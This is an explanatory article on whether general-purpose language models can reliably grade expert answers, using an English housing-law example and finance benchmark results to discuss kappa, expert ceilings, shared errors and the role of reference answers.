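# Can General-Purpose Language Models Grade Expert Answers in Law and Other Specialised Fields?

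## What a judge model does and how its agreement with experts is measured

A judge model is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, prompted to grade or compare answers. The candidate is the model or person that wrote the answer. Researchers use judges to score the tests on which they compare models, developers use them to check products, and some researchers have begun to try them on students' exam scripts. Most judges are general-purpose models with no special training in law, medicine or grading. Marking answers correctly in fields such as law and medicine takes professional knowledge, so it matters whether the judge has that knowledge and how anyone could tell if it didn't.

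Take a short question on English housing law. On 1 June 2026 a private landlord in England gives a tenant two months' written notice to leave and states no reason. Is the notice valid? A candidate might answer:

> Yes. Section 21 of the Housing Act 1988 allows a private landlord to recover possession without giving a reason, if the tenant receives at least two months' written notice. The landlord has met that requirement, so the notice is valid.

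The answer is wrong, although it is clear, cites a real statute and applies the rule to the facts. The Renters' Rights Act 2025 abolished section 21 notices from 1 May 2026, and a landlord now needs one of the legal grounds under section 8, according to *What's changed for landlords since 1 May 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lightfoots. A grader who knew only the old law would give the answer full marks. But a valid notice served before 1 May stays in force until it expires or until 31 July 2026, whichever comes first, or until possession proceedings end, according to Chorley Council's advice page for tenants, *Renters' Rights Act 2025*. If the landlord had served the notice on 20 April, the same answer would have been right. The grader therefore has to know the new rule, the date it took effect and the exception for older notices.

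### What the judge receives and returns

*LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), describes judging as a function that takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to evaluate and, optionally, reference material, and returns a result, an explanation and sometimes feedback for the candidate. In practice, the input is one long text containing instructions, the question and the answer, and the judge replies with a mark and usually a few sentences of reasons. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) makes explicit in its definition that the judge generates this reply as it does any other text, by continuing the input. The judge has only what it learned in training, unless whoever sets it up supplies the current law or a way to look it up.

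In single grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score, a pass or fail, or a yes or no for each point on a checklist. In pairwise grading, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Pairwise grading suits differences that are subtle and hard to express as a number. But it only ranks the answers against each other, so if both answers about the landlord rest on section 21, the judge may still pick one as better. Li and colleagues note that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second in a direct comparison. They also note that it may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

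The judge may be given up to three kinds of help. A reference answer is one the judge is told to treat as correct; in law exams it is the sample solution. Here it might read "No, because section 21 notices ended on 30 April 2026 and the landlord has stated no ground under section 8." A rubric lists the points an answer should contain, usually with marks for each. Here it might give two marks for the abolition, one for the date and two for the need for a ground. Source texts are the materials a correct answer relies on, in this case the new Act and its transitional provisions.

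Each aid leaves a different amount of work to the judge. With the reference answer above, the judge needs little knowledge of housing law to see that "yes" conflicts with "no". Grading is harder when a candidate answer reaches the reference result for a bad reason, or argues for a different result that a specialist would accept. A rubric specifies which points count, but the judge must decide whether a loosely worded sentence makes one of them. Source texts contain the law, but the judge still has to find the right passage and apply it. In reference-free judging, where there is no reference answer, everything depends on the judge's own knowledge. Li and colleagues name this as the method's drawback in fields where the model lacks that knowledge.

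Fields where experts are expensive use judge models mainly because there are too many answers for experts to grade. Gu and colleagues describe the older choice as one between expert assessment, which is thorough but expensive and hard to scale, and automatic measures of word overlap, which are cheap but miss most of what makes an answer good. For *BenGER*, a benchmark for German law, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) collected 13,514 answers from language models, while their human graders wrote 180 reviews. A judge model graded the rest, and the human reviews were used to check its grading.

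### Percentage agreement and kappa

Measuring a judge model's agreement with experts starts with answers that both have graded. Suppose the experts pass 70 of 100 answers and the judge passes 90, including 68 of the 70 that the experts passed.

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 68 | 22 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The judge and the experts agree on 68 passes and 8 fails out of 100 answers, so raw agreement is 76%. That is only six percentage points higher than the 70% a judge would get by passing every answer without reading it.

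Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own pass rate but handed out passes at random. Here both would pass an answer with probability 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63, and both would fail it with probability 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, so chance agreement is 0.66. Kappa is the part of the remaining room that the raters actually fill:

κ = (0.76 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.10 / 0.34 = 0.29

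A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The judge that passes everything scores exactly 0. Percentage agreement and kappa can also differ widely in practice. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 85% of the reference verdicts on a set of chat questions, but its kappa was only 0.51.

Neither figure shows whether the judge is too lenient or too strict. In the table, the judge passed 22 of the 30 answers that experts failed, a false pass rate of 73%. It failed only 2 of the 70 answers that experts passed. For someone who wants a judge to keep bad legal advice from clients, the false pass rate is the most important figure.

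Kappa can be misleading when nearly all answers fall into one category, because chance agreement is then already close to the observed agreement, and a handful of cases can push kappa to zero or below. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a kappa of −0.11 on one quality scale, even though the ratings were identical in 78.6% of cases and never more than a point apart. A low kappa on a sample with hardly any failing answers may therefore reflect the sample more than the judge, and the remedy is to include more bad answers.

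Plain kappa is poorly suited to marks on a scale because it counts a difference of one grade as heavily as a difference of four. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-grade disagreement counts a sixteenth as much as a four-grade one.

### Why a high correlation can hide wrong marks

Many studies report a correlation instead. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of marks follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how closely their rank orders match. Both run from −1 to 1, and neither changes if one grader's marks all rise by the same amount.

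If an examiner gives five exam scripts 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and the judge gives each one 40 marks more (60, 70, 80, 90 and 100), the correlation is a perfect 1 because the two sets of marks rise in step. But with a pass mark of 50, the judge passes three scripts that should fail, the worst of them by 10 marks. Two other measures show the problem. The mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the two marks, is 40. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.20, because it also takes into account how far apart the marks are.

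No real judge is this simple, but milder constant leniency or strictness is easy to miss. Nagl and colleagues report several measures side by side partly for this reason. They point out that a judge's scores can correlate highly with human scores while being far from them, and that good agreement over the whole range does not guarantee agreement at the pass mark. For a student near that mark, only the pass or fail decision may matter.

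### The expert ceiling

All these measures treat the experts' marks as the standard, but experts disagree with each other, in law sometimes drastically. In Hufeld's *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("every marking a different mark"), 23 graders marked 15 scripts from a beginners' exam in German administrative law. Each script received 15 or 16 marks, all from different graders, and all graders had the same sample solution. On the scale of 0 to 18, the lowest and highest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. Hufeld estimates that only about 42% of marks fall within one point of a script's mean. Four scripts had a failing average, but 27 of their 61 marks were passes. Hufeld gave no instructions on how to mark and deliberately did not require experience, so a trained panel might agree more closely. However, universities often employ first-time graders for such exams.

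The expert ceiling is the level of agreement that qualified experts reach with one another on the same answers. A judge's agreement with experts is measured against this ceiling, since a kappa of 0.5 is poor where experts reach 0.9 with one another but about as good as one could hope for where they reach 0.5. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) does this in the usual way, computing kappa for each of the ten possible pairs of five human annotators and comparing the judge's kappa with that range. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), on automatically written survey articles, the judge came close to the ceiling, with an average kappa of 0.65 with the experts, compared with 0.70 among the experts themselves.

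A judge's agreement with experts should be measured in the same way as the experts' agreement with one another, but often it is not. Researchers tend to compare the judge with the average of several experts, which is less noisy than any one expert's mark. Suppose true quality and random error contribute equally to the variance in each expert's marks. Two such experts would correlate at 0.50, but a judge exactly as noisy as they are would correlate at 0.61 with the average of three, so it would look better than an expert without being so. The choice of standard also matters when the judge gives verdicts rather than marks. In one study that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews, the same judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

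The ceiling can also vary within one exam. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) found that Thai bar examiners agreed well where the official marking rules settled how to mark an answer, and disagreed where the rules did not cover it. A single average over both kinds of answer therefore doesn't accurately describe agreement on either.

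### A test for replacing an expert

Even when the ceiling is known, someone has to decide how closely a judge model must agree with the experts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for deciding this. It takes one expert and checks whether the judge is closer to the other experts than that expert is. The procedure needs at least three human graders and usually 50 to 100 answers.

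Suppose three examiners give a script 8, 9 and 13 points, and the judge model gives it 10. The researcher sets aside the examiner who gave 13 and measures how far that mark and the judge's are from the remaining two. The judge's typical distance (the root mean squared error) is 1.6 points and the excluded examiner's is 4.5, so the judge is closer on this script. Across all scripts, the researcher counts how often the judge is at least as close as the excluded examiner, and how often the reverse is true, with ties counting for both. The researcher then uses a statistical test to determine whether the judge's share is high enough, repeats the process with each examiner excluded in turn, and corrects for the number of tests. The judge passes overall if it passes the test against at least half of the examiners.

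The threshold for "high enough" includes a discount because a judge costs less than a person. Calderon and colleagues set this discount at 0.2 for comparisons with experts. A judge that is at least as close on 60% of scripts can therefore count as beating an expert who is at least as close on 70%, if there are enough scripts to rule out luck. A pass means that the judge is an acceptable substitute given its lower cost, but doesn't establish that it is as good as the expert.

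Calderon and colleagues also prove that the ideal judge under this test always gives the experts' average mark, or their majority verdict where the choice is pass or fail. That is sensible when experts differ through inattention or mood. It is less sensible when one examiner has spotted a mistake that the other two missed, because a judge that also misses it scores better than one that catches it.

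A practical difficulty is that the same people must grade a common set of answers, which busy professionals rarely do. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) drop this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They draw a small panel of human grades for each answer, replace one at random with the judge's, and measure whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a set margin. With a standard prompt, models passed in 35% of the combinations of judge and dataset tested.

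### Three meanings of "reliable"

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that, in measurement theory, a reliable instrument gives consistent results when one repeats the measurement, and a valid one measures what it is supposed to measure. By that definition, the judge that adds 40 marks to every script is perfectly reliable. People who ask whether a judge is reliable usually mean one of three other things.

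Ranking systems is the use of a judge model that tolerates the most error. Adding the same bonus to every score leaves the order unchanged, and random errors largely cancel. If those errors have a standard deviation of 11 marks per script, the average over 500 scripts is off by only about half a mark. In 2026, Nagl and colleagues found per-script errors of about that size with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. Five other judges ranked the systems almost as it did, although all of them could share a mistake. Errors that favour one system, such as extra marks for its style, do not cancel.

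A student or a client cares about the mark on one answer, where errors don't average out and an error of 11 marks can turn a fail into a pass. The relevant evidence is the mean absolute error, the agreement at the pass mark and the expert ceiling for single graders. A judge can correlate well with experts over hundreds of scripts, or rank models correctly, and still give an individual script the wrong mark.

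The third concern is whether the judge catches serious errors, which high overall agreement can hide. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, on science answers with known gaps. The model's total marks correlated at 0.92 with the correct totals, but it gave credit for 10.4% of the points candidates had not made, while denying credit for only 0.1% of the points they had made.

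Some errors are also more serious than others. In the earlier example of 100 answers, of which experts fail 30, suppose that 5 of the 30 would cause a client to lose their home or their case. A judge that passes these 5 and makes no other mistake misses every dangerous answer, yet it agrees with the experts 95% of the time and has a kappa of 0.88, higher than many panels of experts reach among themselves.

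## Theoretical arguments on whether grading an answer is easier than producing it

A judge model may have to grade a legal answer that it could not have written correctly. Many researchers expect it to manage, because they think checking an answer is generally easier than producing one. The alignment researcher Jan Leike states this principle in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a recording published by the research organisation FAR.AI. He says it is much easier to confirm a bug that a model has pointed out than to find it. But a judge reading a legal answer usually has to find the mistake without such help.

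### Why checking might be easier

Producing an answer involves search. Someone solving a sudoku tries many numbers before the grid works out, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that any checker can be turned into a producer by proposing answers and testing each one, so the two tasks differ only in the amount of searching required. The P versus NP question in computer science is whether that search can always be avoided, and most computer scientists believe it cannot. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to arguments, where the producer has to find a whole chain of deductions and the checker only tests the chain it is given. In the landlord example, the candidate has to find the governing rule among all of housing law, while the judge is given section 21 and only has to decide whether it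 is the right rule.

Seeing the answer can also help the judge remember. People often recognise a name they could not have recalled, and *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) suggests that something similar is true of language models. A model answering "Is Paris the capital of France?" only has to choose between yes and no, whereas "What is the capital of France?" requires it to pick the right word from its whole vocabulary. A judge that could not have named the statutory section on possession notices might still recognise it when a candidate cites it.

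A judge can check an answer step by step and fail it after finding a single wrong step. Passing an answer is harder because the judge must confirm that every step is correct. If an answer has five steps and the judge assesses each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it assesses all five correctly only 77% of the time.

These arguments are weaker for law than for sudoku. The P versus NP question concerns problems whose solutions are by definition quick to check, so it gives no reason to think that legal questions are among them. For some problems, checking is harder than producing. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026), a paper on formal grammars, points out that a recogniser cannot choose its input. Nor can an examiner. A candidate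 can build an answer on two familiar cases, but the examiner has to assess whatever obscure tribunal decision the next candidate cites. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, observes that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) write in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* that checkers that are accurate, hard to fool and need little computation exist only for formal domains such as mathematical proofs, computer programs and games. *Rubric Curriculum RL* acknowledges a similar limit. Without an exact check, a grader can only estimate an answer's quality, so selecting answers by their grades improves quality on average but does not guarantee that the selected answer is correct.

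### The generation-verification gap

The generation-verification gap puts a number on how much better a model is at recognising correct answers than at producing them. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, have a model answer each question n times and then select one of the n answers. They compare two accuracies:

gap = (accuracy when selecting among n answers) − (accuracy when producing one answer)

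Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly. When it picks from eight of its own answers to each question, its pick is correct 55% of the time. The gap is 15 percentage points. Picking at random would give 40% and a gap of zero.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier defined the gap more generally, as the average quality of a candidate's answers after a judge has filtered them minus the average quality before filtering. The judge and the candidate can be different models. A candidate that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also divide the gap on each question by the room for improvement. If filtering raises the share of correct answers to a question from 40% to 55%, the relative gap is 15/60, or 25%.

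A model can be much more accurate at selecting answers than at producing them and still be a poor grader. If its accuracy rises from 5% when producing to 15% when selecting, the gap is ten percentage points, but it still selects a wrong answer 85% of the time. A model that answers every question correctly has a gap of zero and may grade perfectly. Selecting is also easier than grading, because a model may pick the best of eight answers but still pass the other seven when asked about them one at a time.

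A gap can arise even without any checking. Shafayat and colleagues use majority voting, which selects the answer the model gives most often. If the model gets a yes-or-no question right in 60% of attempts, the majority of nine attempts is right 73% of the time. If it gets the question right in only 40% of attempts, the majority is right 27% of the time. Voting therefore improves accuracy on questions the model usually gets right but reduces it on those it usually gets wrong, where a judge most needs help.

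### Shared mistakes and missing points

The main objection to the optimistic view is that a grader can't detect some errors without the right knowledge. A grader that wrongly treats section 21 as still in force will pass the landlord answer, and careful reasoning won't help because it can't deduce when Parliament's reform took effect.

Song and colleagues make this argument about factual questions in general. They suggest that a model's ability to answer one depends on whether it learned the fact in training, so checking adds little. On trivia questions, they found almost no gap between grading and answering. Davidson and colleagues did find a gap, on facts that appeared in training often enough for a model to recognise but not to recall. The two results are compatible, since neither suggests that a judge can recognise a fact it never saw in training.

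The problem is worse when the judge and the candidate tend to make the same mistakes, as two models trained on similar texts may. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found that the more alike the two models were, the less checking helped.

Omissions pose a different problem, because there is nothing on the page to check. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in answer keys, the lists of acceptable answers that models increasingly write for other models' tests. A reviewer can read and challenge a wrong item, but can notice a missing one only by coming up with it, which is the original task of writing the key. In one of the paper's tests, models detected planted surplus items six to seven times as often as planted omissions. After subtracting false alarms on intact keys, the detection rates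 were 30% for surplus items and 9% for omissions, and the omission rate was not clearly different from zero.

The same logic applies to an exam script that overlooks an issue. The judge has to spot the issue in the facts, as the candidate should have, so it loses the advantage of not having to search. If the judge overlooks the issue too, it has no reason to deduct marks.

### A judge that answers the question itself and compares

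A simple model shows how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose the judge first answers the question itself, then passes the candidate if their answers match and fails it otherwise. Let a be the judge's accuracy, c the candidate's accuracy, and s the chance that their answers match when both are wrong. Assume that each question has one correct answer, the judge compares answers without error, and the candidate is equally accurate on the questions the judge gets right and the ones it gets wrong.

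If the judge's own answer is right, its verdict is always right. If its answer is wrong, it fails every correct candidate answer, and its verdict is right only when the candidate is also wrong but in a different way. The probability of a correct verdict is therefore:

a + (1 − a)(1 − c)(1 − s)

If a = 0.7, c = 0.6 and s = 0.3, then out of 1,000 answers, the judge knows the correct answer in 700 cases and grades all of them correctly. In the other 300, the candidate is right 180 times, and the judge wrongly fails it each time. The candidate is wrong the other 120 times. The judge passes 36 of these answers because they contain its own mistake, and correctly fails the other 84, though for the wrong reason. Overall, the judge gives the correct verdict in 784 cases, or 78%. On the 300 questions it gets wrong itself, its verdict is correct only 28% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected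 from tossing a coin.

Increasing s makes this worse, but the overall accuracy barely shows it:

| Chance that two wrong answers coincide (s) | Correct verdicts overall | Correct verdicts where the judge's own answer is wrong | False pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 28% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 16% | 18% |
| 1 | 70% | 0% | 30% |

When s, the chance that two wrong answers match, doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, overall accuracy falls by less than four percentage points, but the share of wrong answers that pass doubles. A value of 0.6 is realistic. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured that average on one set of four-option questions, where chance alone would give one third. On a yes-or-no question, s is 1 because two wrong answers always match. If the judge is wrong about whether the landlord's notice is valid and compares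 only the conclusions, it will pass a wrong answer and reject a correct one.

The assumption that the candidate does equally well on both groups of questions is doubtful, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for another. Suppose the candidate is still right on 60% of all questions but on only 20% of those the judge gets wrong. With s at 0.3, the overall share of correct verdicts rises to 87% because the judge fails fewer correct answers, so the judge seems to have improved if one looks only at overall agreement. But the false pass rate doubles to 18%, because more of the candidate's mistakes are on questions the judge also gets wrong.

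In this version, the judge passes 61% of the answers, slightly more than are correct. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used each judge's own answers as the answer key. Judges overrated weaker models because judge and model sometimes made the same mistake. They underrated stronger models because a judge cannot credit a correct answer to a question it got wrong.

A judge that writes one answer and then picks a matching one from the n on offer has no generation-verification gap, because its choice is right exactly when its own answer is. A model that does show a gap must be judging some other way, such as by voting over several attempts or examining the answers themselves.

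### What a reference answer changes

A judge given a correct reference answer can use it in place of its own. In the formula, a becomes 1 and every verdict is correct, however poorly the judge would answer the legal question itself, as long as it can recognise when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Wei gives the example of a competition maths problem, where anyone with the answer key can check a final answer immediately.

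Mistakes in the reference also carry over into the judge's grades. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models graded physics answers against a solution the researchers knew was wrong. In the most extreme cases, all five models gave zero to a fully correct answer because it differed from that solution.

A correct but incomplete reference answer can still cause grading errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges without a reference tend to credit wrong answers, but that judges with only a reference mark down correct answers it omits. Legal questions are especially prone to the second error. If a claim can succeed in contract or in negligence and the sample solution discusses only contract, a judge that only compares answers with that solution will penalise a good answer in negligence.

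### Where real judges depart from the model

Real judges do some of what the theoretical model describes. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied 14 open models and GPT-4o, released in 2024 and 2025, as judges without reference answers. In its case studies, judges wrote their own solution and compared it with the candidate's. When judges wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, their own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of cases, so the other rejections must have had other causes.

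Whether a judge catches a wrong answer also depends on the kind of error it contains. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models more often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which a judge can catch without knowing the solution. Stronger models more often made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it, and judges tended to accept the result. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The landlord answer has the second kind of error, since it reasons correctly from one outdated premise.

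There is also evidence that judges can check what they cannot solve. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that models were correct more often when verifying steps in difficult mathematics than when producing them. In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025), judges checked clinical reasoning against an explicit scheme, and often more than 70% of their verdicts were correct where fewer than half of the answers were. That comparison makes the judges look better than they are, because when most answers are wrong, a judge that fails every answer is also right more than half the time.

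Suppose we add this kind of checking to the model, so that on questions the judge cannot answer, it passes 80% of the correct answers because their steps are sound and fails 50% of the wrong ones because it finds a flaw. With c still at 0.6, its verdicts on those questions are right 68% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5), compared with 28% for the judge that only compares. This is fairer to good candidates, but it is more dangerous for clients because the judge now passes 50% of the wrong answers to those questions, up from 30%.

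Another departure is that a real judge rarely answers independently, because the candidate's answer is normally in its prompt from the start. If that answer is wrong, it may pull the judge's own solution towards the same mistake, which raises s. Having the judge answer before it sees the candidate's answer avoids this, but doesn't prevent the mistakes it would have made anyway.

### The parts of a legal answer

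A legal answer combines factual claims about the law, reasoning from rules to a result, and argument that readers can only rate as better or worse. How far a grader can assess work beyond its own knowledge depends on which of these it is grading.

The easiest thing to check in a legal answer is whether the provisions and cases it cites exist. A grading model with access to a database of statutes and cases can look up a citation it has never seen. Without a database, it has to rely on recognising the citation, and an invented case with plausible parties and a plausible year looks much like a real but obscure one. The model also has to read any case it finds, because the case may have decided something different from what the candidate claims.

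Anyone can also look up whether a provision is in force in the relevant jurisdiction, but the judge first has to identify it as something to check. Landlords in England used section 21 for decades, and nothing in the candidate's answer suggests that it has been abolished. Even a judge that can state the new law may accept an answer based on the old one. Davidson and colleagues trained small open models on invented facts and then on updated versions of them. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to verify statements, they often confirmed both the new fact and the old one. If judges treat repealed law the same way, a model could correctly tell a tenant that section 21 notices have ended and still pass an answer that relies on one. Grading would then be harder than answering, and making the judge state the current law first would help. However, the training texts in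 that experiment never stated that the old facts no longer held, whereas commentary on a legal reform usually states that the old law has changed.

Whether a provision applies to the facts depends partly on the text and partly on judgment. The argument about testing an answer in parts fits best here, because the judge can look up the conditions in the statute and check them one at a time. Some conditions, such as a notice period of two months, are easy to compare with the facts. Others require knowledge of how courts interpret the words. For example, whether someone is a tenant or merely has permission to occupy a room depends on case law as well as on what the agreement calls them.

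Missed issues are the hardest part of an answer to check without help. In the variant where the landlord served the notice on 20 April 2026, section 21 was still available. If the tenant had paid a deposit, however, the landlord generally could not give a valid section 21 notice without having protected it in an authorised scheme. A candidate who discusses only the notice period may write an accurate answer and still miss the point that decides the case. The judge can look up the deposit rule in seconds, but only if it first identifies the deposit as an issue.

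A rubric solves this if its writer thought to include the deposit rule. A standard checklist helps too. Chen and colleagues found that letting GPT-5.1 reason before answering almost closed the gap between judging items and listing them when the list was defined by a short explicit rule. Some legal tests are close to such lists. In a negligence claim, for example, a grader can check whether the candidate covered duty, breach, causation and damage. But no such list covers every issue that unfamiliar facts might raise.

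Some questions have no single right answer. On certain grounds for possession, an English court may evict a tenant only if it considers this reasonable, and two good lawyers can disagree about whether it is reasonable to evict a tenant who always pays, but late. A grading model that forms its own view and compares answers with it will mark down a well-made argument for the other side, and so will a model given a reference answer that takes one side. The model can still check whether the candidate used the correct legal test, relied on the facts given and dealt with the strongest opposing point. Examiners themselves differ on how many marks the argument then deserves, and looking up more law will not settle that disagreement.

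## Experiments on questions the judge cannot answer itself

A judge model that grades an answer by comparing it with its own should do worse than a coin toss on questions it gets wrong, while one that examines the answer's steps might still do fairly well. To find out which description fits real judges, researchers need expert grades for many candidate answers and a record of which questions the judge can answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected both for finance questions in *No Free Labels*. The figures below come from the paper's April 2026 revision.

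### The questions and the graders

Financial analysts wrote the 160 questions and reference answers in BFF-Bench (Business and Finance Fundamentals Benchmark). The questions form 80 conversations, each made up of a question and a follow-up. Each question took about an hour to write and check. One conversation asks how IFRS 16, the international accounting standard on leases, treats low-value assets, and then how a two-year lease of telephones affects a company's accounts. The reference answer uses the standard's simplified treatment, spreading the total rent of $21,000 evenly over the two years, which gives an expense of $7,875 for the first nine months. Any judge can check that arithmetic, but it can't work out from the question that telephones count as low-value assets.

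Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot test from 2023. GPT-4 had written the reference answers, 15 of which had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. In one, a lost minus sign gave a triangle an area of 0 instead of 3. The researchers corrected all 15.

Six language models from 2024 each answered the 200 questions, producing 1,200 answers. Three people graded each answer as correct, incorrect or "not sure", and an answer with a single mistake counted as incorrect. Five of the six models then acted as judges. They graded with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human-written reference. In pairwise grading, every pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer. Judges saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the result counted as a tie if a judge picked a different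 answer.

The judges had also answered the questions as candidates, so the researchers knew which ones each judge had answered correctly. GPT-4o, the strongest, had answered 68% of the finance questions and 75% of the others correctly, leaving about 60 that it could not answer.

### Agreement with the experts, split by what the judge knew

The table gives each judge's kappa with the human graders. The "own answer" column shows whether the judge had answered the question correctly as a candidate.

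| Judge | Own answer | Pairwise, no reference | Pairwise, own reference | Pairwise, human reference | Single, no reference | Single, own reference | Single, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
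| Phi-4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Leaving ties aside, a pairwise kappa of 0.78 means that GPT-4o picked the correct answer about 89% of the time. On questions it could not answer, its kappa of 0.30 means about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. When the reference was its own wrong answer, its accuracy fell to about 58%, close to what the answer-and-compare model predicts. With the human reference, its accuracy rose to about 91%. GPT-4o could therefore tell the two answers apart on these questions but didn't know which one was right.

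Without a reference answer, every judge agreed less with the graders on questions it had failed. For the weakest judge, Yi 1.5, the difference in single grading was tiny, because its agreement was poor on all questions.

The single-grading figures are harder to interpret. With the human reference, GPT-4o appears to grade better on the questions it could not answer (a kappa of 0.81) than on those it could (0.59). But kappa depends on the mix of passing and failing answers, which differs between the two groups. GPT-4o's F1 scores, which combine the share of correct answers that the judge passes with the share of its passes that are correct, were nearly the same for both groups (0.84 and 0.86). The margins of error are also wide. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.16 without a reference could plausibly be between 0.02 and 0.30. Pairwise grading gives better evidence here, since half the answers are correct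 in both groups and the mix is therefore the same.

A small judge with good references outperformed a larger judge without them. Qwen 2.5 7B, which had answered only 46% of the finance questions correctly, reached a kappa of 0.63 in single grading with the human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 without references.

A stronger judge can answer more questions itself, which makes its weakness on the rest harder to see. Suppose a judge picks correctly on 89% of pairs when it knows the answer and on 65% when it doesn't. If it knows 70% of the answers, it is right on 82% of all pairs. If it knows 95%, it is right on 88%, and someone who looked only at that figure would not notice that it was still right on only 65% of the pairs where it didn't know the answer.

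### Wrong, random and model-written references

Krumdick and colleagues then varied the reference itself, using only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference shown to the judge | Kappa with human graders |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, checked by humans | 0.61 |
| From a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written, edited to be subtly wrong | 0.21 |

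The margins of error are 0.06 to 0.08, so the human-written references were at most slightly better than the checked ones from GPT-4o. The checked references cost less, because an expert can check a model's draft faster than write an answer from scratch. A reference from an unrelated question did no measurable harm, but a subtly wrong one was much worse than none. Judges given a wrong reference failed many correct answers, though they passed few incorrect ones.

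Kappa was low for wrong references partly because judges followed the prompt, which said that the reference was always correct. A judge that followed this strictly would have failed nearly every correct answer. Judges still passed some of them, usually because they misread the answer as agreeing with the reference, but sometimes because GPT-4o overruled the reference. In one case, the reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account (a tax-advantaged American savings account), and GPT-4o pointed out the error and passed the candidate's correct answer. Catching such errors requires knowledge of the subject, so this protection is weakest on the questions where the judge most depends on the reference.

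### How much the design explains

The human graders saw the same reference answers as the judges and, under their guidelines, had to grade "as if the reference is correct", even if they found an error in it. Some of the agreement between people and models in the human-reference condition therefore shows only that both followed the same reference answers.

Faulty references could also create the central result artificially. If GPT-4o answered a question correctly but the reference was wrong, the graders would mark its answer wrong and count the question among those it "cannot answer". If GPT-4o later graded that question correctly without a reference, this would count as disagreement. Such cases could explain the whole drop from 89% to 65% only if roughly three in ten of the questions that GPT-4o failed had a faulty reference. That is unlikely after the analysts' checks, but a few such cases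 are plausible. One BFF-Bench question asks for the loan-to-value ratio of a class of securities and gives an appraised value of $550,750,000. The reference uses $550,744,248.99, subtracts the part of the loan that the sponsor retains, and gets 34.5%. A candidate who divided by the full appraised value would get 33.3%.

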